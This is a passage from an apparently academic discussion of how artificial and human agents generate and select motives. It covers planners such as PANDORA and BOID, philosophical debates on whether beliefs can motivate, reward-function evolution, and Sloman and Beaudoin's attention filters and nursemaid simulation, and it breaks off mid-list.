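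Wilensky's planner treats planning problems as goals. If two of its goals conflict, it acquires a "meta-goal" of resolving the conflict and plans for it with the same machinery it uses for its other goals. Four general principles, which he calls meta-themes, determine when meta-goals arise: avoid wasting resources, achieve as many goals as possible, maximize the value of the goals achieved, and avoid impossible goals.

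PANDORA, the program Wilensky was building in 1981, simulates its plans before carrying them out. Suppose it needs some nails and a hammer. The normal plan for either is to go to the hardware store, buy the item and come back. The simulation therefore contains two trips to the same store, which triggers the principle about waste. That principle produces the meta-goal of combining the plans, and PANDORA then works out a plan with one trip.

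When goals conflict, the planner first looks for different plans that don't interfere with each other. It can also try to change the circumstance causing the conflict, as a man who is ill on the day of a meeting might ask his boss to postpone it. If nothing works, the planner acquires another meta-goal, to find the most valuable set of goals it can still achieve.

In the newspaper example, the planner might compare having the paper with staying dry and give up whichever is worth less. Wilensky points out that there is often a better choice. John can replace the goal "stay dry" with "stay as dry as possible" and run. Running is only a means, but "stay as dry as possible" is a new end, which John formed by weakening "stay dry" until it was compatible with having the paper. It is not a step towards staying dry, because he has given up that goal.

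The meta-goals are harder to classify. A meta-theme posts a goal when some condition holds, as the battery rule does. The planner may need a lot of reasoning to discover that two plans conflict, but the goal of resolving the conflict then follows directly, like the playroom robot's goal of fetching a ball for a child. The meta-goal is therefore a reactive motive inside a deliberative planner. Wilensky uses the same component, the goal detector, to produce goals from hunger, the needs of other goals and problems in the agent's own plans.

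### Choosing a consistent set of goals

The BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) architecture, from 2001, handles conflicts before planning starts. Each of the four components is a set of rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*, provided that *b* is consistent with what the agent has concluded so far". The program starts with the agent's observations and repeatedly applies the highest-priority rule it can, adding each conclusion to the observations, until no rule adds anything new. It then passes the goals among these conclusions to an ordinary planner.

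Suppose that a nurse has a free evening and has just heard that a colleague is ill. The nurse has one rule of each kind:

- Belief: if the colleague is ill, the evening shift is short of staff.
- Obligation: if the evening shift is short of staff, work the shift.
- Intention: if going to the concert, take the six o'clock tram.
- Desire: go to the concert (this rule has no condition).

The nurse can't both work the shift and go to the concert. In both orders below, beliefs come first and intentions third.

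| Step | Obligations rank above desires | Desires rank above obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The colleague is ill | The colleague is ill |
| 1 | The belief rule adds "the shift is short of staff" | The belief rule adds "the shift is short of staff" |
| 2 | The obligation rule adds "work the shift" | The desire rule adds "go to the concert" |
| 3 | The desire rule would contradict step 2, so it has no effect | The intention rule adds "take the six o'clock tram" |
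| 4 | The intention rule has no effect, because its condition never holds | The obligation rule would contradict step 2, so it has no effect |
| Goals | Work the shift | Go to the concert; take the tram |

The two nurses have the same rules and information, and they act differently only because their priority orders differ. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) call agents social if they put obligations first and selfish if they put desires first. A designer can also rank individual rules, so that a nurse gives up a concert for a colleague's illness but not for a late delivery of towels. In both cases, the designer sets the priorities before the evening begins.

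It is debatable whether this is deliberation, because each rule works much like a reactive motive generator. Pandžić and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original architecture, now think that such rules suit only reactive behaviour. Their revised version, BOID*, adds rules that start from a purpose. In their example, someone on the way to meet a friend, as promised, comes across a drowning child. The original BOID saves the child if the designer has ranked that obligation above the promise, but it contains no reason for the ranking. BOID* includes the rules "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet the friend", so the agent can compare the two purposes.

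This makes the agent's choice easier to explain, but the agent still needs a ranking of lives over promises, and the new rules don't provide one. The original BOID is probably best described as using reactive rules to generate candidate goals and a small amount of reasoning to decide which ones the agent adopts, so the resulting motives are only just deliberative.

An agent can keep a goal it has rejected. The agent that Khan and Lespérance describe wants, in order of priority, to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy. It knows that the PhD is incompatible with either of the others, so it pursues wealth and happiness and keeps the PhD as an inactive goal. If being rich became impossible, the PhD would become active again, and the agent would have to stop pursuing happiness.

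### What the reasoning costs

All of this takes time. In the previous section, ten basic movements allowed a million different six-step plans. Means-ends analysis reduces the search by considering only operators relevant to the current difference. If the table lists two operators for each difference, there are only 64 six-step combinations to examine. How much the search shrinks depends on how good the table is, and a planner that must reduce the difference at every step will miss some solutions. For example, a parent who lives on a one-way street may have to start the trip to nursery by driving away from it.

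Bratman and colleagues note that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that changes in the world will undermine its assumptions. They raise this objection to planning programs that assume the world stays fixed until the plan is ready, and to the idea in decision theory that an agent could recalculate its best action at every moment. The objection also applies to the agent with the inactive PhD, which recomputes its chosen goals whenever the world changes and abandons one if it can commit to an incompatible goal of higher priority. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that this is an idealized form of rationality.

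Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, argues that each goal the planner attends to uses resources, and that past a certain number of goals the agent would spend most of its effort on bookkeeping and search.

Deliberative motives also depend on the agent's model of the world being correct. Rosie wanted a new picture tube because it believed that tubes often burn out and assumed that this one had. The assumption was false, so the motive was useless, even though the reasoning from it was good. A longer chain leaves more room for such mistakes. If the parent is 90% sure of each of three links, and the links are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. By contrast, the warehouse robot's battery rule depends on little more than an accurate gauge.

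An agent's desires can even introduce unsupported beliefs into its model. Pandžić and colleagues discuss someone who wants decaffeinated coffee and knows that they can have it only if the café has some. A programmer might write this as the rule "if I have decaf, then decaf is available". An early BOID-style program could take "I have decaf" from the desire, apply the rule and conclude that decaf is available, without any evidence about the café. BOID* instead treats availability as a requirement for having decaf, so the agent has to find support for it in its other beliefs before adopting the goal.

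## Must every motive serve a reward or a further end?

The parent in the previous section wanted a phone number for the sake of a call, the call for the sake of a battery, and the battery for the sake of a trip to nursery. The chain stopped at the trip, which the example took as given. Two arguments bear on where such chains can stop. According to the regress argument, planning can't be the source of all an agent's motives. Sloman argued in 2009 that a motive need not be chosen for any reward. A hedonist who thinks that every chain of means ends in pleasure can accept the regress argument but reject Sloman's.

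### The regress argument

1. Planning produces a motive only from a motive that the agent already has.
2. A finite agent can't have an endless chain of motives, each derived from an earlier one.
3. Therefore at least one of the agent's motives did not come from planning.

The first premise holds for planners like GPS because GPS takes a goal as its input and has no difference to reduce without one. The second premise assumes only that the agent started at some time and that each planning step takes a while.

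Goals supplied by a user do not refute the argument. If a supervisor types in "deliver pallet 12", that goal did not come from the robot's planning, so the conclusion holds. But the supervisor also got the goal from somewhere, perhaps from a manager. Applying the argument to the whole warehouse, including the people, implies that someone there has a motive that came from neither planning nor an order.

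The conclusion doesn't imply that every agent needs a motive generator that responds to events. A programmer could write "every pallet is in its place" into the robot's memory before switching it on, and it could spend its working life on subgoals of that one goal. The argument for generators rests on Simon's observation that an organism has many needs, which arise at different times.

Ends that support one another in a circle are a harder test. Someone might work to pay for a gym and go to the gym to stay fit for work. Each motive has a further end, but the chain isn't endless. The circle can't explain where the motives came from, because a planner must have one of them before it can derive the other. But it can keep them going once they exist. An agent that drops a subgoal only when it drops the goal above it could carry on working and exercising for years after losing whatever goal got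 it started.

A circle also can't make its members important. Suppose work matters only because it serves fitness, fitness matters only because it serves work, and each passes on a fixed fraction, *p* or *q*, of the other's importance:

importance(work) = *p* × importance(fitness)

importance(fitness) = *q* × importance(work)

Substituting one equation into the other gives importance(work) = *pq* × importance(work). If *pq* is less than 1, the only solution is zero. If *p* and *q* are both 1, any number is a solution, so the equations don't determine how important work is. So a person who cares about both must care about at least one of them for itself, or for something outside the circle.

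### Can a belief produce a desire by itself?

The first premise is less secure if "planning" is widened to "reasoning". In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished motivated desires, which people reach by deliberating, from unmotivated ones, such as hunger, from which deliberation can start. Followers of Hume think every motivated desire can be traced to an unmotivated one. Nagel thought reasoning could sometimes produce a desire that did not depend on an earlier one.

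Philippa Foot, who endorsed Nagel's argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel would grant that the man wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but we can say this simply because he is shopping for that reason. The desire therefore need not be one of the causes of his shopping, and his belief about tomorrow may have been enough to move him.

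Much of moral philosophy depends on whether beliefs can motivate without a prior desire. If they can't, a callous person can know that someone is in pain and stay unmoved without making any mistake in reasoning. Nagel wanted to show that such a person does make a mistake in reasoning.

Pigden objects in *A Niggle at Nagel* that the argument proves far less than its admirers think. If John is a son, it follows that he has or has had parents, but nobody would conclude that his parents played no part in producing him. In the same way, the man's desire may follow from the description of his action and still be a cause of that action. This seems decisive against Nagel's inference, though his conclusion could still be true.

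Pigden accepts that much. He takes a desire to be the basis of a disposition to do many different things. A man who wants to avoid hunger tomorrow will shop, but he will also tend to accept a neighbour's leftovers if he thinks they would be enough, and to look for his wallet if he can't shop without it. Pigden thinks someone could conceivably act on the belief about tomorrow without any of these other tendencies, but that it would be psychologically weird.

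Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, states the Humean view as the principle that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. He calls this principle "Desire Out? Desire In!". He thinks it is a fact about human psychology but not true of every possible agent, so a single human counterexample would refute it.

Stephen Darwall gives the example of Roberta, who sees a film about the treatment of textile workers and decides to give a few hours a week to promoting a boycott, supposedly without any earlier desire that this would serve. Sinhababu's account of desire suggests a way to check, because on his view desires also cause pleasure and displeasure and direct attention. If the film upset Roberta, she probably had an aversion to other people's suffering before she did any reasoning. But an opponent can say that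 she was upset because she had just recognised a reason to help. I don't think the case favours either side, since both predict the same feelings.

### The designer's reply

An engineer who tried to build Nagel's shopper would find that a belief in a store does nothing by itself. The engineer would have to add something like this:

```
if BELIEFS contains "unless I do A, I will be hungry tomorrow":
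    add "do A" to DESIRES
```

This rule takes no desire as input, so Nagel is right that a motive can arise without an earlier one. But the rule is itself a motive generator, and it did not come from planning. The resulting motive is deliberative because the robot reasoned about what shopping would achieve, though that reasoning produces a motive only because the rule exists.

A Humean can say that the rule is just the desire to avoid hunger in another form. *A* can be any action, so the rule can make the robot shop, accept leftovers or look for its wallet, which is most of the disposition Pigden describes. If the engineer had written "go shopping" instead of *A*, the rule would be too narrow to count as that desire.

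So the reply shows that beliefs and inference are not enough, and that some mechanism has to connect them to goals. That settles the engineering question but not the philosophical one, because the code for the shopping rule would look the same whether the rule was a requirement of reason or only a preference. A theorem prover needs a rule that takes it from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", and nobody regards that rule as a matter of taste. Nagel thought that practical reasoning has a structure of its own in much the same way. If the shopping rule is part of that structure, an agent without it is irrational, but if it is more like a liking for ice cream, an agent without it is merely different.

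*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* recommends asking which present mental event causes the action in each of Nagel's cases, and why the action happens when it does. The robot acts when it does because the arrival of the belief triggers its rule. The book's chapter *Nagel's Internalism* adds that if desires are what motivate people to accept the principles of practical reason, Nagel has for practical purposes conceded to the Humeans. The robot avoids that problem because it doesn't accept its rule for the sake of anything. But Nagel would still need an argument that every rational agent must have such a rule.

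The Humean argument also assumes the point in dispute. Wallace argues in *Normativity and the Will* that moral requirements may have to be able to motivate people who recognise them, but that this supports the Humean view only if all motivation ultimately comes from desires that reason does not guide.

### Luck and d'Inverno's hierarchy

Some computer scientists define an autonomous agent in a way that ends the regress. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines objects, agents and autonomous agents in the formal specification language Z. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) adds a bottom level, the entity. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below it and adds another.

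| Level | What it must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | At least one attribute | Anything identifiable |
| Object | At least one action it is capable of | A cup standing unused on a table |
| Agent | At least one goal | The same cup, holding someone's coffee |
| Autonomous agent | At least one motivation | A robot that generates goals from hunger and achievement |

This use of "agent" is much wider than the usual one, since a cup neither senses nor acts. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies someone's goal, not that it has a goal of its own. They think it is useful to distinguish a cup that serves a goal from one that doesn't, because the difference affects how others treat it. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea has to judge whether a customer is still using it before taking it away.

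The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker. If the drinker could also only adopt goals from others, the search for the source would never end. Luck and d'Inverno say they introduce autonomous agents to escape this infinite regress. An autonomous agent generates goals from motivations, which do not derive from anything further. Greed, their example of a motivation, may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, but it doesn't itself describe a state of affairs to bring about. A "motivation" in their sense is therefore part of the mechanism that produces and ranks motives, rather than a motive itself.

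The machinery works as follows. The agent has a store of known goals and a function that assigns a number, the "motivational effect", to any set of them, given its present motivations and the goals it already has. It then adopts a set *G* such that

effect(*G*) ≥ effect(*H*)  for every set *H* of known goals.

Their 1995 paper describes a hypothetical robot on a car production line with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Suppose fitting a tyre normally has an effect of 6 and recharging an effect of 1, so the robot fits tyres. When its battery runs low, the effect of recharging rises to 9, and the robot adopts that goal instead. If the robot is about to overheat, pausing scores highest. The function rates whole sets of goals, so it can give a low number to two goals that are each attractive but can't be achieved together.

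These definitions make the conclusion of the regress argument precise, but they don't add a reason to believe it. They also make it rather easy for an agent to count as autonomous. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, treats autonomy as absolute in theory, so an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. The production-line robot therefore qualifies, even though the 1995 paper defines its "achievement" as fixing tyres to cars, which is presumably the factory owner's goal.

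The robot also picks its goals because they score highest. If the score counts as an expected benefit, then all of the robot's motives are based on reward, even though some of them serve no further end. Showing that a chain of ends stops somewhere therefore does not rule out that it stops at reward.

### A motive without a reward

Sloman's argument is about whether a motive has to be selected for a reward at all. It can be set out like this:

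1. A state is a motive because of its effects in the agent, such as giving a planner something to achieve.
2. A mechanism can produce a state with these effects without representing any reward.
3. Therefore an agent can have motives that are not reward-based.

The playroom robot, which copies its desires from its beliefs, is enough to support the second premise. Sloman concedes that it shows only that such mechanisms are possible, not that evolution used them in animals or people.

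Critics could reject the first premise and say that nobody really wants something unless getting it would please them. In Sinhababu's account of desire, people do feel pleased when they come to think that something they desire is more likely, roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire. But he rejects the hedonist's conclusion that pleasure is what they desire. A football fan is pleased by a win because she wanted the team to win. An engineer could likewise give the playroom robot a pleasure signal that rises whenever it fulfils a desire. Unless the generator used that signal, the robot's desires would still come from copying beliefs.

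### Is the robot maximising something anyway?

One can always describe the robot as maximising a reward that nobody has noticed. Let *s* be a situation and *a* an action, and define

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot does in *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot now earns the greatest possible reward in every situation, but so does a thermostat, and so would a robot that drove into walls. Economists have a more useful version of this idea. If a person can rank any two options on a finite list, and the rankings never form a circle, one can assign a number to each option so that the person always chooses the option with the highest number.

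If the reward numbers are derived from an agent's behaviour, they can't explain that behaviour. The claim that every motive serves a reward is then true of anything that behaves consistently, and it doesn't explain how the motive arose. Sinhababu reports that critics of the Humean theory similarly complain that it is trivially true if "desire" covers any state that can combine with a belief to cause action. He responds by giving desire several features that a state could turn out to lack, and anyone defending the claim about reward needs to define reward in a similar way.

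An obvious candidate is that the agent must contain a quantity that affects which motives it adopts. A program that estimates the payoff of each possible goal has such a quantity, and so does Liu and Schubert's planner, which looks for the course of action with the highest expected reward. Changing the estimates may change what the program chooses, but the playroom robot has no such estimates.

### Rewards in the history of the generator

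A more substantial objection concerns the generator's origin. Perhaps an animal copies the events around it only because copying benefited its ancestors. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives the best worked-out account of how this kind of selection could shape motivation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get more reward. The usual theory takes as given the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the agent gets, but Singh and colleagues ask which reward function would give an agent the greatest evolutionary fitness.

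They separate reward from fitness, which stands for reproductive success. An agent with reward function *r* lives out its life in an environment *E* and leaves a history *h*, and a fitness function *F* scores the whole history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness over the environments that the agent might meet:

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*(*r*, *E*)) over *E*.

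In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary from one environment to the next. Each step on which the animal is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty animal can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned rewards according to hunger and thirst alone. The best one was:

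| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers its reward by a further 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst while the animal was hungry. Penalties much larger or smaller than 0.04 worked less well, and some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the animals didn't eat often enough.

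The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box normally held food, which escaped unless the animal ate it on the step just after opening the box. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than other hungry states. The animals therefore learned to open empty boxes, which would have looked like play to an observer, and they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared.

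These results count against the idea that a motive must represent whatever made it useful. Selection favoured animals that went to water and opened boxes, and the reward functions it favoured reflect more than fitness. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) explains why people care about food for its own sake and not only about having offspring. Food has been good for people throughout their evolutionary history, but only the individual knows where today's food is, so it makes sense for evolution to fix the desire for food and leave the search to the individual.

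A later simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), has no central fitness score. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, and whether it reproduces or dies depends on its age and energy. Reward functions that help the population grow should spread, although no part of the program selects them for that effect.

But all of these agents learn from reward during their lives, so the simulations can't show that motives arise without it. Sloman's opponents can even use the simulations as a good explanation of behaviour that looks unrewarded. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made play and exploration enjoyable because they contributed to reproductive success. They also hold that an animal's reward signals always come from inside it, for example from its dopamine system. A young animal that copies what it sees may therefore be getting a reward that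 an observer would miss.

Sloman can accept all this as an account of some animals. The definition of *r*\* does not require that what is selected be a reward function. One could instead score motive generators by the lives of the agents that have them, and keep the best generators. Fitness would then explain why a generator exists, but expected benefit would still not be the agent's reason for adopting any motive. Similarly, a company may install smoke alarms to lower its insurance premium, but the alarms go off because they detect smoke.

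Training raises the same issue. Suppose an engineer trains a robot with rewards for picking up litter and then switches the rewards off. If the robot learned to estimate future reward, as the animals on the grid did, it may still choose by those estimates, in which case its motives are reward-based. If training only strengthened a rule that sets the goal "litter in the bin" when the robot sees litter, its motives are architecture-based, and reward played a part only in its training.

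We don't know which of these two evolution mostly produced, and they can look much alike in a playing animal. In *Re-biologizing RL*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that evolution is necessary but not sufficient to account for agency in reinforcement learning, and they look to the origin of life for the rest of the explanation.

### Is "motive generator" only a label?

Psychologists often explain behaviour by naming a motive. They say, for example, that monkeys work at puzzles and people persist with difficult hobbies because they have a need for competence. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that this doesn't explain what the need is or how it produces the behaviour, which they call the black-box problem. The psychologist has posited something that generates the behaviour, and that something needs explaining too. Murayama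 and Jach call it a "motivational homunculus", after the little person in the head who was supposed to explain how people see.

They limit their complaint to broad motives behind complex behaviour. They don't accuse psychologists of arguing in a circle, because someone who posits a need for competence can predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They worry that the explanation seems so satisfactory that researchers stop looking for the mechanism. The explanation also makes the need hard to study. A researcher who wants to measure its effect on exam results must decide whether to control for self-esteem, which requires knowing whether self-esteem is part of the need.

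The complaint applies to some of the designs in this section. Luck and d'Inverno's greedy agent robs a bank because that goal has the greatest motivational effect, but they deliberately leave open how greed determines the size of that effect. Until someone specifies this, "greed" is mostly a label. "Reward" can also be a label, if it means only that people explore because they find exploring rewarding. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying both the reward function and how their animals learn from it.

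The battery rule from the earlier sections contains no homunculus, because neither comparing two numbers nor adding a record to a list involves wanting anything. The same is nearly true of the playroom robot's generator, but Sloman's outline does not specify which beliefs the generator copies.

Murayama and Jach propose specifying the computations that produce the behaviour, as one would have to for a robot. High-level motivation would then be a pattern that people recognise in their own experience and behaviour, rather than the cause of it. Some motives are still causes. If someone deletes "be charged" from the warehouse robot's store, for example, the robot stops heading for the charger. The need for competence may be different. A monkey may have no single state that amounts to wanting mastery, only many small generators that make it want to see what happens when it pulls the latch.

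## How does an agent choose which new motives to think about?

An agent with many small motive generators can soon have more motives than it can think about. A generator needs little more than a test and somewhere to put its result, so hundreds can run in parallel. Planning is slow, and a planner can handle only a few goals at once. If the warehouse robot had a rule for every shelf and every customer, it could gain forty new goals on a busy morning while it was still planning for the first.

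The robot could compare its goals and plan for the best combination, but forty goals have about a trillion combinations. Norman points out that choosing the best one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is sure to stay fast as the number of goals grows. Cruder comparisons also use up some of the time they are supposed to save. Norman's agent therefore keeps most of its goals outside its "focus of planning attention", the limited set of goals it is currently considering acting on. Something other than the planner has to control which goals enter that set, using very little computation.

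### Insistence and the attention filter

Sloman proposed in 1987 that a filter should stand between the mechanisms that generate motives and those that deliberate about them. Each new motive gets an insistence value, a quickly computed measure of how strongly it demands the agent's attention. The filter passes on only the motives whose insistence exceeds a threshold. In outline:

```
when a mechanism generates or re-activates a motive m:
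    insistence(m) := a quick estimate of how important
                     and urgent m is
    if insistence(m) > THRESHOLD:
        pass m to the deliberative mechanisms
```

The threshold varies with what the agent is doing. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) gives the example of a hungry agent that detects a rare source of energy while under attack. Its reactive mechanisms produce a motive to approach the source, with fairly high insistence. But the attack has raised the threshold above that level, so the agent may never consider the motive. Without the attack, a motive with the same insistence would have interrupted the agent's thinking.

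A filter like this saves a lot of work. Comparing 40 motives with one threshold takes 40 comparisons, instead of the 780 needed to compare every pair.

Estimating insistence must also take little computation. If the agent had to reason about a motive's consequences to decide whether to reason about the motive, the filter would use up the reasoning capacity it is meant to protect. Beaudoin and colleagues therefore give the mechanisms that assign insistence the same computational limits as reactive mechanisms, and say that nobody could design perfect ones. Sloman called such mechanisms "fast but stupid", and Norman adds that the stupidity is an unwanted result of the speed.

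Suppose the warehouse robot treats louder noises as more insistent. Someone drops a tray in the canteen, and the robot stops planning a delivery to consider the noise. A pipe drips silently onto a pallet of paper, but the motive to move the pallet never reaches the threshold for attention. Raising the threshold would prevent some needless interruptions, but the robot would miss more leaks. Better rules could reduce both kinds of error, until they took too long to apply.

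The simplest version of the idea uses a single number and a single threshold, but Beaudoin and colleagues also allow different rules for different subjects. For example, a parent may learn to see certain situations as dangerous to their child, and such threats may then get through without the parent's mind storing a number for them.

### Importance, urgency and cost

Insistence affects only whether the agent considers a motive. Once it does, the agent can assess the motive more carefully. Beaudoin and Sloman name four things to assess: importance, urgency, cost and opportunity.

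Importance is how much the motive matters to the agent, and urgency concerns time. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before it is too late. Beaudoin and Sloman call this terminal urgency. A student who loses five points for each day an essay is late faces gradual urgency, because the result gets steadily worse. Urgency can also fall as time passes. A gardener who has missed the planting season has no reason to hurry until the next one.

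Pursuing a motive takes resources, including time to plan and the time and materials to carry out the plan. An opportunity is a situation that reduces the resources needed. A robot that is already passing the charger, for instance, has a good reason to charge now even if its battery is half full.

Insistence is supposed to reflect a motive's importance and urgency, but it doesn't always. Making a will is important, yet many people go for years without the thought of it interrupting them. Beaudoin and colleagues think a motive could even be insistent without being at all important or urgent, and their extreme example is a tune stuck in someone's head.

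Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that a careful assessment always ends in a number. They describe an administrator who won't tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds and opposes any proposal that implies it. He doesn't need to calculate anything to do this, though one could say that he gives the norm an infinite value. They also doubt that health and good social relations can be measured on one scale. If all goals could be measured that way, a person who preferred A to B and B to C would always prefer A to C, and they think that people's preferences don't work like that.

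If they are right, no single number can rank an agent's motives correctly. That matters less for insistence than for a final choice, because a filter only has to determine whether to interrupt the planner. The administrator can use a numerical threshold for interruptions and still refuse to weigh fairness numerically against other goals.

### The overloaded nursemaid

Beaudoin and Sloman designed their simulated nursery to test these ideas. Robot babies move around several play areas with ditches at the edge. A baby can fall into a ditch, run out of power or become ill, and in crowded areas some babies start hitting others. The robot nannies report such problems to the nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the nursery.

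Although the nursery contains many robots, the design is meant to model one mind. The nannies serve as the nursemaid's senses and limbs, and their signals represent new motives reaching a planner that cannot deal with them all. Each signal describes a problem and has an intensity, which is the basis for its insistence.

| Problem | What determines the intensity | What the nursemaid tends to do |
|---|---|---|
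| A baby is close to a ditch | How close it is | Have a nanny carry it to the middle of the area |
| A robot has a low charge | How low the charge is | Send the robot to the recharge point |
| A baby is hitting others | The number of babies in the area | Isolate it |
| A robot is dead | Nothing; the intensity is always high | Have a nanny remove it |
| A baby is missing | Its age and the time since the last report of it | Ask the nannies what they can see |

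The nannies send all but the last of these signals. No nanny can see that a baby has wandered into an area without a nanny, so the nursemaid has to infer it and send a signal to itself.

The ditch rule is a quick estimate that can go wrong because it makes intensity inversely proportional to the baby's distance from the ditch and ignores the baby's speed and direction. A baby one metre from the ditch and walking away therefore produces a signal twice as intense as a baby two metres from it and running towards it. If the threshold lies between the two intensities, the nursemaid considers only the baby that is safe.

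### One motive from signal to plan

Beaudoin and Sloman describe an episode in the nursery. A nanny detects that a baby's charge has fallen below the limit and sends a signal. This produces a reactive motive, that the baby be charged.

The signal must then pass the filter. If the nursemaid were rescuing a baby from the edge of a ditch, the filter's threshold would be high, and a signal that the battery is moderately low might not pass. In this example it does pass, but so does a signal that one area holds too many babies.

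The nursemaid now has to decide which problem to work on first. Beaudoin and Sloman call this deliberation scheduling. The nursemaid sets the order by assessing the two motives, as thoroughly as the available time allows. If a motive is clearly important and urgent, it can skip estimating how long planning would take and use that time to plan instead. In the episode, it deals with the overcrowding first, and tells a nanny to move a baby to another area.

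The nursemaid has just turned to the low battery when it notices that an old baby is missing. The signal for a missing baby is more intense if the baby is old, and this one interrupts the planning. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area and makes a note to send one out if the baby doesn't turn up soon. While it waits, it goes back to the low battery.

The recharge point is in area 4, and bringing in another baby would overcrowd that area. The nursemaid therefore tells one nanny to take the baby that needs charging to the recharge point and another to move a different baby out of area 4. The goal of charging the first baby is still reactive, but the goal of making room for it is deliberative because it is a subgoal.

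Meanwhile, another baby also has a low charge, and the nursemaid pays no attention to it. Beaudoin and Sloman do not consider this a design fault, because an agent with limited resources has to neglect something. They wrote the episode by hand while Beaudoin was still programming the system, so it illustrates how the parts should work together but is not evidence that the design keeps more babies alive than a simpler one would.

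An interrupted plan can also go out of date. When the nursemaid returns to the problem of the low battery, the baby may have moved or the recharge point may be occupied. The design requires the nursemaid to store enough detail to resume its planning, and to judge whether to resume or start again.

### Generactivators

A baby's charge stays low until the baby reaches the recharge point, so the nanny may send the same signal many times. If each signal created a new motive, the nursemaid would soon have dozens of copies of one problem. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal processing in autonomous agents*, Beaudoin called the mechanisms that respond to such conditions "generactivators". A generactivator creates a motive if the agent doesn't have it yet and re-activates the existing one if it does:

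```
when the trigger condition for m holds:
    if the agent has no record of m:
        create m
    otherwise:
        activate the existing m again
    assign m an insistence for the present situation
```

The warehouse robot's battery rule also avoids duplicates, but it leaves the existing goal alone. Re-activating a motive gives it another chance to pass the filter. Suppose the nursemaid is busy when the baby's charge falls to 20%, and the filter holds the motive back. At 15% the generactivator activates the same motive again with a higher insistence, and it may get through. Repeated attempts can make up for some of the filter's mistakes. They help less when a baby is running towards a ditch, since it may fall in before the next attempt.

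Norman reports that the filter in the thesis has a threshold that depends partly on how busy the agent is. The nursemaid also has an "eye" that it must move from room to room. While it looks at one room, its information about the others gets older. Where the agent looks affects which motives can arise, because no generactivator can respond to a danger in a room the eye hasn't visited.

Beaudoin now uses the plainer term "motive generators" for mechanisms that both generate and activate motives (*More about the significance of mental perturbance*, blogged as luccogzest).

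### Motives that keep getting through

Re-activation can also bring back a motive that the agent has already considered and rejected. The motive interrupts the agent again because its trigger still holds and its insistence is still high. A grieving person may decide not to think about the death until after work, but be thinking about it again five minutes later.

*Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) uses the term perturbance for a partial or total loss of control of attention. In its account of grief, attachment to the dead person keeps producing insistent motives, and the mind takes a long time to reorganise itself. Beaudoin and colleagues compare perturbance to thrashing, in which a computer has too many tasks for its resources and spends its time switching between them instead of finishing any. They think the mind needs no part whose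 function is to produce perturbance, just as nobody designs a computer to thrash.

Any rule that makes rejected motives less insistent for long enough to prevent perturbance will also suppress some that have become worth reconsidering. For example, the nursemaid might reject the goal of charging a baby because the recharge point is full. If the rule then made that goal less insistent, the nursemaid would not consider it again when a place became free.

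Wright and colleagues do not claim that the human mind has the architecture they describe. The comparison with grief makes it plausible that people have some filter like this, but other mechanisms could produce the same intrusive thoughts.

### Norman and Long's alarms

The nursemaid has to deal with most of its problems soon after they arise, but a warehouse manager may accept an order on Monday that nobody should prepare until Friday. *Alarms* (Norman and Long, 1995) describes a single system that decides when an agent should think about a goal, whether the goal came from a decision or an automatic process.

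A D-goal is a goal that the agent generates by making a decision. The agent has "demons", small programs that each watch for some condition. When a customer places an order, a demon reports it, and the agent considers whether the order is acceptable. If it is, the agent adopts the goal of filling the order. The goal is deliberative, although a demon's report prompted it.

An R-goal is a goal produced by replenishment, an automatic process that involves no reasoning. Some R-goals recur after a fixed period, such as the goal of buying milk, where the period depends on an estimate of how long a pint lasts. Others follow a timetable, as hunger does for someone used to eating at eight, one and six. R-goals are reactive motives triggered by the passing of time, whereas a drive responds to a reading such as the battery's charge. Replenishment can therefore produce the goal of buying milk when a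 visitor has just brought some, but it spares the agent a lot of thought. Norman and Long note that an agent that restocks an item every Thursday doesn't normally need to consider it for the rest of the week.

The agent puts every goal of either kind into an alarm, which is a pair (*g*, *f*) where *g* is the goal and *f*(*t*) is the alarm's intensity at time *t*. The alarm works more like an alarm clock than like Sloman's emergency "alarm" mechanism.

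For a D-goal, the agent works out *f* from its estimates of the following quantities:

- *d*, the delay time, before which it would make no sense to act. An order of frozen food, for example, should not stand in the loading bay for hours.
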